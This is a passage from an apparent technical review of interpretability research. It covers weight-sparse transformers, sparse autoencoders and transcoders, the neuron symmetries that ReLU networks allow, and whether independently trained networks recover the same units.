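They sampled nonzero weights from feed-forward layers, set each to zero in turn, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to identify those places, such as one that returns true when the token is "import" or "from".

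They scored a function by restoring the weight only where the function was true. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss, and restoring it in those places removes 90% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else instead removes 10%, the score is 0.9, the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1. They counted a weight as interpretable if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true for at most half of the tokens. A function that was true for a random set of tokens would score at most about 0.5.

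The functions then had to work on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required the average score to be reliably high:

| Model | Interpretable weights, one new sample | Interpretable weights, ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

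The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which lies between the results of the two tests. The most informative comparison is between the two story models, which come from the replication and share an architecture. Switching the language model that writes the functions changed the percentages by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

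Some weights may fail only because the functions are too simple. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function of a single token scored −0.98, while a function that also took the eight preceding tokens as input scored 0.83.

Even a successful function shows only when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. It can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Several of these weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

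### The gap between the theorems and the transformers

The theorems about sparse mixing also measure sparsity by the number of connections, but none of them applies to these transformers. They assume that the data have a true description with sparse connections, and that the learned model fits the data exactly with no more connections than the true description has.

Nobody knows whether Python code has such a description, or how many connections it would need. Gao and colleagues chose the number of weights themselves, and deleting the smallest weights after each step is not guaranteed to find the best network with that many. Even the best network might not have a unique set of units, because the theorems require connections to fixed observations, and this network's connections run between layers of learned units. The only evidence that these units match concepts is therefore experimental.

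### Cost and scale

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips are designed to multiply large, dense blocks of numbers, not scattered nonzero weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense blocks are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones. Better software could make sparse models more efficient, as could reviving the many neurons that go dead in training, but Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match dense ones.

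They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still described both the cost and this limit as unsolved. Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and to look for similar circuits in larger dense models. They have also begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones.

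Whether sparse training is worthwhile depends partly on how hard dense models are to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in an ordinary language model add to its output. Although a neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, they found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

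## Training-time and post-hoc sparsity compared on the same units

A sparsity limit during training applies to the network's own neurons, while a sparse autoencoder learns new directions in the activations of a trained network. Whether the two methods can find the same features depends first on how much the network constrains the choice of axes.

### Which changes of axes a network allows

If the next step in a network is only a matrix, it can undo any rotation of the activations. If a ReLU acts on each unit first, the next matrix can undo an invertible change of axes M only if some matrix M′ satisfies ReLU(Mh) = M′ReLU(h) for all activations h. Suppose M replaces the first of two units with their sum. ReLU(h₁ + h₂) bends wherever h₁ + h₂ = 0, but a weighted sum of ReLU(h₁) and ReLU(h₂) can bend only where h₁ = 0 or h₂ = 0. So no row of M can mix two units. The one nonzero entry in each row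 must also be positive, because ReLU(−h) is not a multiple of ReLU(h). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves in general that ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling of the units. For GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, the allowed changes are also combinations of reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

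TopK constrains scale more tightly because it compares units with one another. If two units have values 3 and 2 and only the larger is kept, doubling the second changes which one is kept. All the units must therefore share a common scale.

If we rotate the activations before training an SAE, we can rotate its encoder and dictionary to match and get exactly the same loss. The directions it learns therefore depend on the statistics of the activations, not on the axes along which the network applies its nonlinearity.

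### Fixed axes do not make two networks agree

The symmetry argument concerns changes to one network that preserve its function, but two separately trained networks can solve the same task with different functions. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two ReLU neurons on XOR, a task where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different random starting weights led to six distinct networks in two families. The pattern of similarities between input representations in one family was almost unrelated to the pattern in the other.

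Two simple solutions show how this can happen. Network A adds the outputs of two units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Network B has the units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and subtracts twice the second from the first.

| Input | Correct answer | Units of network A | Units of network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
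| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Both networks produce the correct output for every case, but no reordering or rescaling turns the units of one into those of the other. A limit of one active unit would rule out network B, so sparsity can narrow the choice between solutions as well as fix the axes of one solution. In a large network, it may still leave more than one solution.

Even when the function is fixed, spare neurons allow a wider range of representations. A network can split a neuron into several copies, or add neurons whose effects cancel. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the range of representations compatible with a given function grows with width until it reaches a limit.

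They also show that choosing the network with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove this freedom. Suppose a neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight must equal 4. The squares of 4 and 1 sum to 17, while those of 2 and 2 sum to 8, the minimum. Neurons that cancel each other add to the sum without changing the output, so the smallest network by this measure excludes them. In general, the minimum is twice the sum of the neurons' absolute contributions, which is an L1 norm. Under some further conditions, the similarities between inputs are then unique for a given function. This rule would still not reconcile networks that compute different functions, such as A and B.

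Experiments on ordinary networks have found only partial agreement between the neurons of separately trained models. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), researchers connected two separately trained copies of a network with a linear map and found that a neuron-to-neuron matching usually could not describe the relation between them. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found some neurons that fire on the same inputs across separately trained models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that the number of shared neurons grows more slowly than the total in both language and vision models, so larger models share a smaller fraction of their neurons.

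### A recovery test with known vectors

Unlike most language models, the Sparse Transformer has known directions that an SAE should find, namely the vectors that the neurons add to a layer's output. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested whether an SAE recovers these vectors in the middle layer of their main model.

They trained an SAE to reconstruct the layer's output and a transcoder, which has a similar sparse design, to predict that output from the layer's input. Both had 8,192 atoms with 8 active at a time, like the layer itself.

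The recovery score is the cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest learned atom, averaged over all the true vectors. A perfect score is 1. Random directions would score about 0.24, because with 8,192 atoms in 256 dimensions, some atom will lie fairly close to any vector by chance.

The SAE's atoms scored 0.465 on average and the transcoder's 0.709. These scores would correspond to angles of about 62 and 45 degrees if every match were equally good. The transcoder did much better but was still far from recovering the whole dictionary.

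Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with other sparsity levels and two other designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, using three random seeds for each. BatchTopK limits the average number of active atoms over a batch instead of fixing the number for each input. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

| Design | Active atoms | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
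| TopK | 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The scores varied by no more than about 0.0002 between seeds. The seeds may still have produced different atoms, since two dictionaries can be equally far from the true one in different directions.

#### Why good reconstruction was not enough

The SAE's normalised squared error was only 0.038, against 0.010 for the transcoder. The data were almost ideal for an SAE, because every output is a sparse, nonnegative combination of 8,192 fixed vectors. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can reconstruct outputs well using directions that are geometrically convenient but play no part in the computation. A transcoder has to reproduce how the layer responds to its inputs, which rules out many of these directions.

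They find the result surprising because the SAE receives its target as input, which should make its task easier. But the transcoder could reproduce the layer exactly by copying its incoming and outgoing weights, whenever at least eight neurons had positive values. An SAE with the true dictionary would have to identify, in one encoder pass, which eight vectors produced the sum it receives, so the true dictionary may not give the SAE its lowest loss. This difference cannot fully explain the result, because the transcoder also outperformed the SAE with 4 active atoms, when it could not copy the layer exactly.

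The layer again has far too many possible combinations of active neurons for a data set to meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems. It also has 32 vectors per dimension, compared with 1.3 in the synthetic benchmark where a TopK SAE recovered 85% of the features.

The test measures recovery of the vectors this model uses, which need not be the only sensible description of the stories it was trained on. But using an SAE to explain how a model computes its answer requires finding the model's own vectors, and in this test low reconstruction error was a poor indicator that the SAE had found them.

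### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse layer to study how polysemantic neurons can arise. They trained a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons (1,024) to imitate the sparse layer's outputs, and it reached a normalised error of 0.078.

For each sparse neuron, they measured the average activity of every dense neuron while the sparse one was active, then scaled these averages to sum to 1. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of each sparse neuron's total. Each dense neuron, in turn, drew 80% of its total from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that respond to unrelated patterns, including body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

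The figure of 150 is close to what the compression alone implies. If each of 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 dense ones, each of the 1,024 dense neurons must be used by 160 sparse ones on average. Each sparse neuron used only about 20 dense neurons instead of spreading over all of them, which is more informative. Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to use the same dense neurons.

The weights showed a similar pattern. The researchers averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons associated with each dense neuron, counting stronger associations more heavily. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's weights, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

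This experiment shows that compressing many sparse features into fewer neurons produces polysemantic neurons. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the dense layer was trained to imitate a sparse one. A layer that is trained directly on text may never have had a sparse counterpart.

### How far ordinary neurons already go

Ordinary networks also apply their activation functions to individual neurons, so their neurons might be useful units without any sparse training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages.

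Earlier comparisons often used the outputs of feed-forward layers as the "neurons". These outputs come after the layer's second matrix, so the activation function does not single out their axes. When Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before that matrix, the circuits were about 100 times smaller, as we would expect from the symmetry argument.

With a better method for estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated that behaviour. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller. Using neurons also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error, which can itself become part of a circuit.

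Small circuits do not show that each neuron has one meaning. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. These tests show what the neurons do on such questions, but the same neurons may have other roles on other inputs.

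#### Splitting a neuron without changing the output

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides existing polysemantic neurons into subunits. For each neuron, the method takes the inputs that activate it most and records how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. Inputs with similar contributions form a cluster, and each cluster gets its own subunit. The method gives each incoming weight to the subunits whose clusters rely on it most, or divides it equally if no cluster clearly dominates.

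Suppose a neuron has weights 2, 3 and 1 from units that detect dogs, violins and bright light. The method might split it into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). A brightly lit dog gives the input (1, 0, 1), so the subunits output 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original neuron's 3.

On the vision network DINOv2, DUNE raised the similarity score for a unit's strongest inputs from 36 to 65, compared with 57 for the best SAE. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE, while replacing the activations with SAE reconstructions usually lowered it. However, DUNE's subunits are not sparsely active. For example, the violin subunit above responds weakly to the dog picture. Subunits of different neurons can also represent the same concept.

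Exact reconstruction does not identify the subunits, because two identical subunits with weights (1, 1.5, 0.5) would also add up to the original neuron without separating any concepts. The clustering determines the split, so the result depends on the assumption that different concepts reach a neuron through different units. Bağcı and colleagues report 92% similarity between repeated runs of DUNE, against 87% for an SAE designed for stability. But DUNE has no random starting weights, and all its runs analysed the same trained network.

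### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of sparse training while studying an existing model. They trained a weight-sparse transformer alongside an already trained dense one and linked the two with bridges before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder that maps dense activations to sparse ones and a decoder that maps them back. It works like an SAE, except that the sparse model also uses the code in its own computation.

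The training objective rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrid models, which switch from one network to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions. The code must therefore both reconstruct activations and support a computation with few connections, much as a transcoder must reproduce a layer's behaviour.

In one test, the researchers changed a channel of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was smaller but in the expected direction.

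Both tests used four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The results show that the bridges can translate some meaningful changes, but not that the dense model computes its answers with the same circuit. The researchers suggest limiting the computation needed for larger models by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

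### Would retraining find the same units?

Researchers have measured the agreement of SAE features across random seeds many times, with as few as 1.1–3.9% of features matching in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026). There is much less evidence of this kind for sparse training, and the Sparse Transformers provide none because they all share one seed.

The closest available comparison comes from Sheng and Fu, who trained models from three random seeds at each of five levels of weight sparsity. They measured how much the highest-scoring groups of connections overlapped between circuits from different seeds, the same method they used to compare circuits from dense and sparse models. The overlap between seeds was 36% for dense models, rose to 55% when 75% of the weights were zero, and fell back to 38% when 90% were zero.

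Two models can share a group of connections without sharing a single neuron, so these figures do not measure agreement between neurons. The overlap between seeds also has no random baseline, so part of the increase may be due to chance. In a separate test that repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model, random selections of groups overlapped by about 76% in a sparse model and 60% in a dense one.

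A direct test would be to train several Sparse Transformers with different seeds and pair their neurons one to one. The test should compare when the neurons fire, not their weight vectors, because two of these models can do the same computation in differently rotated residual streams. Dense models of equal width would show how much agreement comes from width alone, and randomly rotated activations would show how much arises by chance.

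Interpretability scores cannot replace this test, since they can be high even for random structure. Agreement between seeds is more informative. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that a large subset of SAE features in GPT-2 reappeared with another seed, but few did when the model's weights were random.
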